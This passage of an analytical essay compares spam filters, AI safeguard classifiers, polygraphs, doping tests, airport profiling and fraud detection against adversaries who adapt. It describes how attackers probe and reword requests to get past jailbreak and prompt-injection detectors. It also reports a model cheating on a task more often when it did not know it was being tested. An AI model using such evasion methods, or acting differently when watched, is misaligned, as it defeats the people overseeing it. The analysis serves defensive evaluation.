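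The adjusted filter recovered impressively, but it had advantages that a real one would lack. It was given the changes the sender could make and the penalty the sender incurred for each, and the sender chose disguises believing that the filter had not been adjusted. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to step in, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

### What a sender can learn by testing the filter

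The sender in that game also had complete knowledge of the filter, which is unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a sender could learn about a filter just by sending test messages to an account behind it and noting which ones it blocked.

A sender needs only one message that passes the filter with few more changes than necessary, and can find it without reconstructing the filter. Lowd and Meek studied filters that add up a weight for each word, as naive Bayes does. They proved that a sender can always find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. The number of test messages this takes grows only as a polynomial in the number of words the filter considers, so the search stays manageable for a computer. It may be much harder to find out whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision, but the sender doesn't need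 to know that.

To test this in practice, they trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, and ran the search 1,000 times against each filter with each of three word lists. The search used a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the search could not start, which were 16% against one filter and 28% against the other.

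A program can easily send nine thousand messages, but an email provider might notice them and change the filter before the search had finished. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter would stay useful if the provider retrained the filter often.

### Recall against an adapting sender

Dalvi and colleagues' game suggests a stricter measure than ordinary recall. Recall against an adapting sender is the share of harmful messages that a filter still catches after every sender has made the cheapest alteration that gets through, wherever that alteration costs less than the message earns. If r is ordinary recall and a is the share of caught messages that senders could profitably alter, then:

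recall against an adapting sender = r × (1 − a)

Suppose a filter catches 950 of 1,000 spam messages in a test, a recall of 95%, but the senders of 600 of those 950 could each make a change that gets the message through and costs less than the message earns. If they all make the change, the filter catches only the remaining 350, and recall falls to 35%. Misses rise from 50 to 650, 13 times as many as the test suggested.

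Raising the filter's test score may not improve its recall against senders who adapt. If a new version catches 980 of 1,000 spam messages as originally written, up from 950, but senders can easily disguise all 30 of the extra messages, recall against those senders is still 35%. A change that makes messages harder to disguise, so that only 300 of the original 950 are worth altering, raises that recall to 65% and leaves the test score at 95%.

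Nobody can calculate this measure from old spam alone, because it also depends on what senders earn and what changes cost them. Recall in live traffic doesn't measure it either. If the senders of the 350 hopeless messages give up, only the other 650 arrive, and all of them get through. Recall would then be zero, even though the filter would be keeping out 35% of the original spam.

### Fixed and adapting attacks on AI systems

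Some tests of AI safeguards now report results for disguised requests separately. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five products that screen requests to language models. They also asked six general-purpose models to label each request as harmful or not. The harmful requests included 330 plain ones and more than 4,000 adversarial ones, which used known kinds of jailbreak.

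LLM Guard, an open-source product, caught about 80% of the adversarial requests and fewer than 1% of the plain ones. Mistral Large, a general-purpose model, caught 64% of the adversarial requests and 87% of the plain ones. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both. (The paper's summary table appears to have the two column headings swapped, so these figures follow its breakdown by type of harm.) Depending on the mix of requests, a single recall figure for LLM Guard could be almost anything up to 80%. The benchmark's overall score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms, so a filter that never flagged anything would score 0.50 out of 1. LLM Guard scored 0.70.

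The researchers ran these tests in January and February 2025, and newer models would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that they collected the requests in advance, so nobody adjusted them in response to the product under test. Attackers who do adapt get past most of the published defences that researchers have tested this way, including all twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

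A defence can do much worse against adapting attacks than against fixed ones, even within one study. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material an agent will read, to divert it from its task. With no defence, fixed attacks took over one kind of agent in 89.3% of runs. A detector called SnapGuard cut that rate to 15.9%, but it rose to 80.6% when the attacker could adjust to the detector over at most ten rounds.

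### The price of retraining

A developer can respond to a successful attack by training the classifier to recognise it. Zhang and colleagues did this with another detector, WARD-2B, which had barely reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate from 91.5% to 0% against agents that see only the screen, and from 87.0% to 0% against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

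Retraining raised the share of harmless pop-up windows that the detector flagged from 1.1% for both kinds of agent to 38.9% for the first kind and 76.7% for the second. These pop-ups were copies of the attack pages with a legitimate notice in place of the harmful content, so they were unusually hard to tell apart from attacks. But false alarms also rose from zero to more than 40% on harmless pop-ups from an older benchmark. The retrained detector's perfect result was against the same fixed attacks it had trained on, so it is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to the new version.

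Fawcett had explained that this happens because spammers want their spam to be indistinguishable from legitimate mail. The more alike the two become, the more legitimate mail a filter must block to stop the spam.

Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off in June 2026. The US government had placed export controls on its Fable 5 model three days after launch, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. That figure is recall on one known technique, so it is closer to WARD-2B's result after retraining than to recall against a sender who adapts. Anthropic also says the technique gave access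 only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could do too.

Developers can later reduce how many harmless requests they block. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious at launch, and in August it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still barred dual-use work, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the company's later judgement is right, most of the biology requests it had been blocking were safe enough to answer.

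Retraining also creates a new vulnerability. Barreno and colleagues point out that if a filter learns from incoming mail, senders can supply some of its training data. They might send harmless messages that share the vocabulary of a planned spam campaign, so that the filter learns to let those words through. Or they might mix ordinary words into obvious spam, so that the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Careful labelling by hand makes these attacks harder but slows retraining.

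### Visible and hidden safeguards

Lowd and Meek's sender learns only because the filter's decisions are visible. Fawcett suggested that designers might hide their methods from adversaries, and Anthropic tried something like this with Fable 5. When its safeguards detected a request about developing cutting-edge language models, they made the model's answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

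AI researchers objected strongly, and within two days of the launch Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. The company explained that it had hidden the safeguard because "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", while invisible ones can be aimed more narrowly and produce very few false positives (quoted in Simon Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026). It called that choice the wrong trade-off.

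The way spam senders adapt to filters shows why a safeguard that users can see has to be broader than one they can't. A user who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again. If the classifier flags only clearly harmful requests, a small change may be enough to get through. To make this harder, the developer also has to flag requests that resemble harmful ones (Anthropic calls this a safety margin), and many of those come from people with legitimate aims. A user who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted has less reason to reword the request, so a hidden safeguard can be narrower. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

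Hiding a safeguard can do harm that its false positive rate does not measure. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it, and can't report a mistake they don't know about. The developer then loses complaints that would have helped it find false positives. Users may also discover the safeguard by comparing answers with one another or with those of another model. In this case, Anthropic itself had disclosed the practice in the long safety document that accompanied the model.

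### Why spam filters still work

Most people who use a large email provider see little spam and seldom lose a message that matters, even though the filter's recall fell to zero in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments favoured the sender, who could spend up to 20 units on each message and faced no consequences for having sent spam before. Real bulk senders have much less to spend, and a provider can learn from their past behaviour as well as their messages.

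Bulk spam earns very little per message, so a disguise has to get many messages through before it pays for itself. Suppose each delivered message earns a hundredth of a cent on average and a new disguise costs 20 dollars' worth of work, so the sender needs 200,000 deliveries to break even. If the provider learns to recognise the disguise after 50,000 deliveries, the sender has earned 5 dollars, for a net loss of 15. The filter has made the campaign unprofitable despite missing 50,000 messages.

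Some misuse of AI, such as writing cheap advertising copy for fake products, has similarly thin margins. But one good answer may be worth thousands of dollars to a person who wants help with a weapon or a valuable cyberattack, or may matter for reasons unrelated to money, so even an expensive disguise can be worthwhile if it works once. Anthropic says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". That should put off casual users, but it will deter determined ones only if the money and effort required outweigh what they hope to gain.

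The provider in the example also needs to find out quickly when it has been missing something. This is easy with spam, because a campaign reaches many people who don't want it, and some of them report it. Filtering companies also get a steady supply of new examples from spam traps, which are addresses they publicise only to attract spam. Dangerous help from a language model is harder to discover, because the only person who sees the answer is usually the person who wanted it.

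AI developers therefore depend more on their own searches of past conversations and on outside researchers. After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic invited researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It had announced the new classifier 18 days after the government's order, which is fast for an AI safeguard, but Anthropic had a written report of the technique and had taken the model offline in the meantime.

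Email providers can also judge a message by its sender's history, which is hard for a spammer to change. A spammer who rewrites the text is still using the same address or machine, and a new address has no record of good behaviour to offset suspicious content. AI companies can do something similar with accounts. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* says that the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove these filters after a period with few or no violations.

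This works less well when a banned or restricted user can easily open another account. It offers no protection when people can download the model and run it on their own computers. It also requires the classifier to have caught a user's earlier attempts, so someone who gets through the first time keeps a clean record.

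## Polygraphs, doping tests and airport checks: screening people who want to pass

Whether a test's measured error rates hold depends on whether the person taking it can respond to it, and on how far a response can change the result. This matters more than whether the test is used in medicine or security, which is the division that tumours and spam might suggest. An anti-doping laboratory uses much the same kind of chemistry as a hospital, but on samples from people who may be trying to defeat it. A traveller who has forgotten a penknife in a coat pocket does nothing to hide it, so an airport scanner's miss rate for forgotten penknives is as stable as a cancer test's.

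### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's heart rate and other bodily signs during questioning, and an examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen laboratory staff for spies, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the scientific evidence for this practice.

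The committee's worked example has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which the committee thought was better than anyone could expect of real polygraph screening. The index summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The last three rows of the table below are calculated from the committee's counts.

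| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. An employer who passed everyone without a test would do slightly better, at 99.9%, but would catch no spies.

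The low precision in this example comes from the rarity of spies, not from anyone trying to beat the polygraph. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the suspicious threshold would catch 800 of them along with about 1,440 loyal employees, for a precision of 36%. The friendly threshold would still miss 80% of the spies, because the base rate affects the miss rate only through the choice of threshold. An agency that can't investigate 200 loyal employees for each spy has to pick a threshold at which most spies pass. The National Research Council stressed that this trade-off holds even if no deceptive examinee uses any trick.

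Bowel cancer screening also calls back many more people than have cancer, but a colonoscopy can then settle most cases. The committee pointed out that the polygraph has no comparable follow-up test. It advised any agency that used the polygraph to treat a failed test as a reason for detailed investigation, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

The Department of Energy later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the suspicious threshold, this cut would reduce false alarms from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. It would also raise the base rate of spies among those tested if spies are more common in the most sensitive jobs.

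Even the assumed accuracy was generous. One study by the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute reported an index of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 78%. But examiners found out immediately when they had wrongly judged someone deceptive and could look for another explanation, which sometimes led to that person's removal from the study. Nobody looked for other explanations when the test caught a guilty person. In an experiment by other researchers, examiners failed to identify 66% of the guilty.

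### What countermeasures add

Countermeasures are things a person does during a polygraph test to appear truthful. The National Research Council describes laboratory studies, mostly by Honts and colleagues, in which even very brief training in countermeasures made deceptive people substantially harder to detect. Most of their studies also found that examiners were poor at noticing countermeasures, although examiners commonly say they can notice them.

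These experiments leave the size of the problem uncertain. The volunteers had committed only mock crimes and had little to lose, and in most studies the examiners were experimenters or research assistants. One research group produced most of the evidence. The committee found no published study of highly motivated people with extensive training, the group a security agency worries about most. It thought the effect could be larger or smaller in real examinations than in the laboratory.

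The worked example shows how hard such an effect would be to notice. If four of the eight spies who fail at the suspicious threshold learned to pass, recall would fall from 80% to 40%. But the number of employees who fail would drop only from 1,606 to 1,602, so an agency that monitored its failure rate would see almost no change.

The four spies who learn to pass would probably not be a random sample. The committee expected foreign intelligence services to try to prepare their agents for the test, so the best-prepared spies may also be the most damaging. In the formula for expected harm, r would fall and L, the average loss from a miss, would rise. Innocent people also use countermeasures, because they are nervous or distrust the test, and some experiments suggest that this can make them look deceptive.

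People can also respond in ways that help the agency. Someone who believes the polygraph works may confess, or may never apply for the job. The committee thought such effects likely, but attributed them to people's belief in the polygraph rather than to its accuracy. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. Recall doesn't measure this benefit, because it is calculated for a fixed number of spies. Belief in the polygraph is also dangerous among officials, who may relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

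### The sensitivity of a doping test and of the whole system

An anti-doping laboratory can be right about nearly every sample it receives and still miss most of the athletes who dope. An assay is the laboratory procedure that looks for a substance. Its sensitivity is the share of samples containing that substance that it flags. The sensitivity of the whole system is the share of doping athletes whom it catches, which is roughly:

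system sensitivity = share of dopers tested × share of their samples with a detectable substance × assay sensitivity

Suppose officials test 80% of the athletes who dope, 10% of those athletes' samples contain a detectable substance, and the assay finds it 95% of the time. The system catches 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.95, or 7.6%, of dopers. A perfect assay would raise this only to 8%, while doubling the share of samples with a detectable substance would raise it to 15.2%. That share is the factor athletes can influence, by choosing when to dope and what to take.

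The World Anti-Doping Agency oversees tests on several hundred thousand samples a year, and 1–2% come back positive. The athlete biological passport tracks a person's blood or urine values over time and looks for suspicious changes, so it depends less on catching a substance while it is still in the body. Its results suggest that about 14% of athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) describes an attempt to estimate the true figure by asking 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

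In a survey, an estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. The medical review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that biological tests at the same events were positive in 0.5% and 3.6% of cases. Dividing these rates by the survey estimates gives a system sensitivity of about 1% at the World Championships and 6% at the Pan-Arab Games. These ratios are rough because the survey covered a whole year and every banned substance or method, whereas a test at a championship can find only what is still detectable that day.

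### How far to trust the survey

The survey protected athletes by making a "yes" ambiguous. Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question about the birth date. Otherwise, they answered one about doping. Only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

The researchers could still work out what share of athletes said yes to the doping question. About a third of athletes should have had the harmless question, and if half of those truthfully said yes, they account for 17 in every 100 athletes. At the Pan-Arab Games, about 55 in every 100 said yes to whichever question they had. The other 38 must have come from the 67 who had the doping question, and 38 / 67 is about 57%.

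This calculation assumes that people followed the instructions. Anyone who taps a button at random says yes half the time, so if every athlete had done so, the survey would have put doping at 50%, which is close to both estimates. But if only 10% of those at the World Championships had doped, more than four in five athletes there would have had to answer at random to produce the survey's estimate. Pressing yes regardless of the question would distort the result more, and about three in ten athletes doing that would be enough. Some may also have misunderstood what counts as doping.

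Other errors would make the estimates too low. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* warns that surveys of this kind probably undercount doping because they rely on athletes to report it honestly. Hiding which question each person answered should help, and *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* cites a meta-analysis in which such designs gave more valid estimates than direct questions.

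Researchers still dispute the 2011 figures. Many athletes at the two events answered a different kind of anonymous question, which asked only how many items on a list were true of them. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) revisited the original estimates using further evidence, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of the two methods.

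The tests would have missed most dopers even if the survey had greatly overestimated doping. If the true rates were only a quarter of the estimates, the tests would have caught about one doper in twenty at the World Championships and one in four at the Pan-Arab Games. Neither figure would be much evidence of the laboratory's quality.

### When a profile does worse than chance

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computer system, CAPS, that scored airline passengers on their ticket-buying history and picked out those with the highest scores for closer checks. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a terrorist group could do better against this system than against random searches. Their argument rests on five premises:

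1. An airport has the staff to search only a fixed share of passengers thoroughly, 8% in their example.
2. The profile changes slowly, so a person it ignores today will probably escape it next month.
3. Passengers can tell when the system has picked them out, because staff question them or unpack their bags.
4. A group member who flies without a weapon or any harmful plan risks nothing, even if the system picks them out.
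5. The group has varied members, and it needs only one whom the profile overlooks.

If all five hold, the group can send members on harmless flights until it finds one the system repeatedly fails to flag, and then use that person for the attack. The searches the profile directs at other people are wasted.

To put numbers on this, Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and an ordinary check 25% of the time. If the airport picks 8% of passengers at random, the chance of catching the attacker is:

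0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

Under CAPS, the airport uses the profile to pick 6% of passengers and picks another 2% at random. An attacker who is certain to escape the profile faces only the random searches:

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%

The profile therefore does three percentage points worse than chance. It could do far better against an attacker who has never tested it. If it picked out half of such attackers, the chance of catching one would be 0.75 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.48, or 51%. A tester who measured the profile on past terrorists would record a catch rate of about 51%, even though the chance of catching an attacker from a patient group would be only 26%.

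Attackers can take only a limited number of trial flights, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several profiles and numbers of trial flights. After four flights on which the system had ignored the attacker, the profile did worse than random selection, and after six it was useless. Better profiles made little difference. In the most accurate one, terrorists scored an average of 70 out of 100 and other passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. By those figures, the profile would pick out roughly five in six members of a terrorist group on a first flight, so the group would have to try about six people to find one it would not pick out.

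In the model, that search carries no risk, which is the argument's main weakness. If the authorities kept watching people the profile had flagged, each trial flight could expose the group. With a one-in-ten risk per flight, four flights would give about a one-in-three chance of exposure before any attack. A lone attacker has no colleagues to send instead, and a small group may have nobody who escapes the profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss accept that even a crude profile can stop many individuals.

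Improving the ordinary checks would also help much more than random selection does. If ordinary checks caught 40% of armed attackers instead of 25%, the random system would catch 42.8%. The 75% and 25% detection rates were arbitrary, so the three-point gap is best read as an illustration.

Random selection provides a chance of being searched that practice cannot reduce. Schneier on Security's *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007) discussed its adoption at Los Angeles International Airport. Random selection works only if passengers can't find out in advance whether they will be searched. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012) responded to a warning that the bar code on US boarding passes revealed whether a traveller would get a full or a limited check. It suggested using a pair of dice at the checkpoint instead.

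Random selection would protect a chatbot much less than an airport, because a refused user could try again, whereas an attacker caught with a bomb could not. If a developer applied a strict filter to a random 8% of requests, someone it blocked could resend the same request and would probably avoid the filter.

### Seeing the result, trying again and choosing the time

These cases suggest asking, for any safeguard, whether the tested party can see the result, whether they can try again, and whether they can choose when to be tested.

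| Safeguard | Sees the result? | Can try again? | Chooses when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph at work | Usually | Seldom, but can practise elsewhere | No |
| Doping test | Yes | Yes, unless a positive test brings a ban | Chooses when to dope, but not always when to give a sample |
| Airport profile | Yes | Yes, for the price of a ticket | Yes |
| Chatbot filter that refuses requests | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes |

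Polygraph screening gives examinees few opportunities to practice, but the committee still worried about countermeasures because a foreign intelligence service can rehearse its agents on its own polygraph. People can similarly practice evading a safeguard classifier if they can privately run a copy or close imitation of it, and limits on their accounts don't prevent this.

A chatbot filter is more exposed to evasion than the other three screens, but developers can change some of the answers in the table. Restricting accounts after repeated violations makes it harder to try again. Developers can also search stored conversations with a classifier built after those conversations took place, so users can't reword their messages to get past it. This can't take back a dangerous answer, but it can lead to a ban or an investigation.

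Anti-doping authorities have put much of their effort into the timing of tests. US athletes in the highest-risk group must name an hour for every day of the year when officials can find them for a test. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes* found no more doping in high-risk sports than in others, and suggests that closer testing there, along with education, may be one reason.

An AI model that detects it is being tested is like an athlete who knows the date of a doping test. In a tentative experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

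## Fraud detection: when the base rate and the labels depend on the detector

Card issuers also run classifiers against people who adapt, and they learn about much of the fraud they miss because cardholders complain. We can therefore use their records to roughly test the fixed-population premise, which is that attempts don't change as detection improves. UK banks stop a larger share of attempted card fraud than they did in 2016, but criminals attempt more of it, and losses have hardly fallen.

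### From payment to label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system modelled on one that a payments company uses every day. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is blocked. Simple rules then refuse payments that are plainly fraudulent. These rules have to be fast, and they have to raise very few false alarms because each false alarm stops a genuine purchase.

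Once a payment has gone through, the system compares it with the cardholder's habits. Hand-written rules give it a suspicion score, which might be 0.95 for a payment made within an hour of one on another continent. A classifier trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators receive the most suspicious payments, phone the cardholders and block any card that a thief has used. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) puts the time available for the first, real-time checks at about a hundred milliseconds. Investigators may take from a few minutes to several days to reach an alert from the later checks, and the thief can keep spending in the meantime.

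Only about 0.2% of the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied were fraudulent, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Investigators can check only so many alerts a day, so staffing sets the threshold. If they have time for 100 cards a day, the system sends them the 100 most suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a day with 50 fraudulent cards, 40 of which are among the 100 checked, so recall is 80% and precision is 40%. No system could have got precision above 50% that day, because at most 50 of the 100 checked cards could be fraudulent. The system sends the same number of alerts every day, so that number doesn't show how much fraud is happening.

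The investigators' verdicts arrive quickly, but they cover few payments, nearly all on suspicious cards. Every other payment stays unlabelled until the cardholder disputes it or the company treats it as genuine by default, perhaps after a month. The company therefore has no recent labels that represent payments as a whole. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues respond by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their estimates.

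### Missed fraud that counts as genuine

If neither the detector nor the cardholder notices a fraud, the company's records show a legitimate payment. Bolton and Hand (2002) warn in *Statistical Fraud Detection* that the extent of this mislabelling may remain unknown. Whether a case gets a correct label depends on earlier decisions about it, a general problem that researchers call selective labels.

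Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 1,000 of the fraudulent payments, so its true recall is 50%. Cardholders report another 600. Nobody notices the last 400, perhaps because the amounts are small, and after a month the bank counts them as genuine. It therefore calculates its recall as 1,000 / 1,600, or 62.5%.

In general, if r is true recall and s is the share of misses that come to light:

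measured recall = r / (r + (1 − r) × s)

If true recall is 50%, measured recall is 62.5% when 60% of misses are discovered, 91% when 10% are, and 100% when none are. When a language model gives dangerous help, usually only the user sees the answer, so the share of misses discovered is probably close to zero.

Selective labels can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose the bank tries a new detector on the same million payments, and it catches 900 of the 1,600 known frauds and 300 of the 400 that nobody noticed. Its true recall is 1,200 / 2,000, or 60%, compared with 50% for the old detector. But the bank measures its recall as 900 / 1,600, or 56%, compared with 62.5% for the old one, and counts the other 300 frauds it caught as false alarms. If the bank retrains either detector on these records, the 400 unnoticed frauds become examples of genuine payments.

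Money laundering is harder still, because investigators may need years to establish that a transfer was part of a scheme. A 1970 law requires US banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, and launderers responded by splitting larger sums into smaller deposits at several banks. Bolton and Hand remark that such adaptation can lead to the pessimistic view that "only the incompetent money launderers are detected". If so, a classifier trained on known launderers would learn mainly to recognise the incompetent ones.

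One remedy is to check some cases at random, whatever their score. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels cannot establish how risky a bank's current automatic approvals are unless the bank also assumes something about how fraud changes. The proof uses two scenarios that both fit all the data the bank has, one in which every payment it is about to approve is genuine and one in which every payment is fraudulent. Because the outcomes have not arrived yet, no calculation on the existing data can distinguish the two.

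With Deng's method, the bank therefore computes a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from random audits, then adds an allowance for change, which is an assumed rate of change multiplied by the average age of the labels. Suppose the bank will tolerate fraud in 1% of automatic approvals, its labels are 30 days old on average, and it assumes the risk can rise by at most 0.02 percentage points a day. The allowance is 0.6 percentage points, so the estimate from the audits must be no higher than 0.4%.

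In simulations on three collections of financial data, with the allowance set to zero, this method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. People still had to review between 24% and 46% of cases, including the audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually created more work than they saved. The method is vulnerable to adversaries because it assumes a rate of change, and a criminal who discovers a new technique can raise the risk overnight.

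### Attempts and losses in UK card fraud

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the banking industry's figures for fraud on UK-issued cards. In the table, attempted fraud is the sum of prevented fraud and losses, and the shares and averages are calculated from the report's totals.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | £986m | £1,333m |
| Lost | £618m | £595m |
| Attempted | £1,604m | £1,928m |
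| Share of attempted value prevented | 61% | 69% |
| Cases with a loss | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |

The share prevented resembles recall weighted by value, although it leaves out fraud that nobody noticed. If criminals had attempted the same amount in 2025 as in 2016, the improvement from 61% to 69% would have cut losses by 20%, to about £495 million. Losses fell by 4% instead, because attempts rose by 20%.

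Better prevention may not have caused that rise. People also spent more on their cards, and losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p for every £100 spent. The totals for attempts are also uncertain, because a thief who tries the same card several times may add to the prevented figure each time. The number of attempts changed, but these totals can't show why.

Changes in the kinds of fraud are more informative. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who discover that a very large payment attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. The UK figures fit that pattern, with twice as many cases and less than half the average loss. UK Finance attributes the lower average to stronger customer checks, such as one-time passcodes, which criminals now trick people into revealing.

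Criminals may also move to a different kind of fraud, a shift that criminologists call displacement. When Bolton and Hand wrote, counterfeit cards were the largest source of card fraud in the UK. UK Finance credits chip technology with the decline in counterfeiting since 2008, and by 2025 counterfeiting caused £4.7 million of losses, less than 1% of the total. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not adopted chips. Purchases made remotely with stolen card details, which chips do not prevent, accounted for 71% of losses. Some of this remote fraud would have happened anyway as shopping moved online.

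A similar shift may be under way from fraud without the account holder's permission to fraud in which criminals trick the account holder into paying. In 2025 losses from the first kind, which includes cheque and remote banking fraud as well as card fraud, fell by £41 million to £703 million, while losses from the second kind rose by £92 million to £576 million.

Within the second kind, losses fell to their lowest since 2020 for most scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else. Banks can sometimes stop these by checking the payee's name. Scams in which the victim intends to pay the criminal, such as for a fake investment, grew by 35%. This pattern is consistent with criminals moving to where banks' checks are weakest, but it doesn't show that they did. Investment and romance scams can take years to come to light, so many of the 2025 cases began earlier, and different criminals may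 be responsible for each type. UK Finance also has an interest in the comparison, since it represents banks and wants technology companies to pay more of the cost.

None of these figures measures deterrence, because a fraud that nobody attempts leaves no record.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Treating the population as fixed is a mistake whenever would-be offenders respond to the detector. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, named this kind of mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who for years had only nature to contend with. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who choose where to patrol partly by how many people speed.

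Tsebelis used a model called the inspection game. Suppose an inspection costs the authority 10, an undetected offence costs it 1,000, and an inspection detects an offence with probability r, which is the inspection's recall. If a share x of people offend, an inspection saves the authority 1,000 × r × x on average. It is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the saving equals the cost:

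x = 10 / (1,000 × r)

The offence rate is therefore 1% if inspections are perfect and 2% if they detect half of offences.

Now suppose an offence brings the offender a gain of 100, and a detected offender pays a penalty of 2,000. If the authority inspects a share y of people, an offender expects to pay 2,000 × r × y. Offending stops being worthwhile when this reaches 100:

y = 100 / (2,000 × r)

The authority inspects 5% of people if inspections are perfect and 10% if they detect half of offences. Game theorists call the combination of inspection rate and offending rate a mixed equilibrium, because each side varies what it does and neither can gain by changing its own rate. If inspections were perfect and fewer than 1% of people offended, inspections would cost more than they saved. The authority would then inspect fewer people, and offending would become safer and more common.

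Doubling the penalty to 4,000 halves the inspection rate, from 5% to 2.5%, but leaves the offence rate at 1%, because the offence rate depends only on the authority's costs and the inspection's recall. This contradicts the usual economic account of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968. In the summary by Dominic Spengler, of the University of York, Becker's result is that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with the minimum effort at detection.

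Recall matters much more in this game than in a fixed population. In a population of 100,000 with 1,000 offences, an authority that inspects 5% of people with perfect accuracy detects 50 offences and misses 950. If recall halves and nobody reacts, it detects 25 and misses 975, an increase in missed offences of less than 3%. Once both sides adjust, there are 2,000 offences, of which the authority detects 100 and misses 1,900. Missed and detected offences are both double their original numbers, so an authority that judged itself by the number of offenders caught would think it was doing better.

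### Objections to the inspection game

Economists have disputed the claim that penalties don't affect offending. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls it misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion. If a tax authority keeps the fines it collects, for example, a larger fine also makes each audit more profitable. In the game above, an authority that gained a fine of 1,000 on top of the 1,000 it saved would inspect until the offence rate fell to 0.5%. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending.

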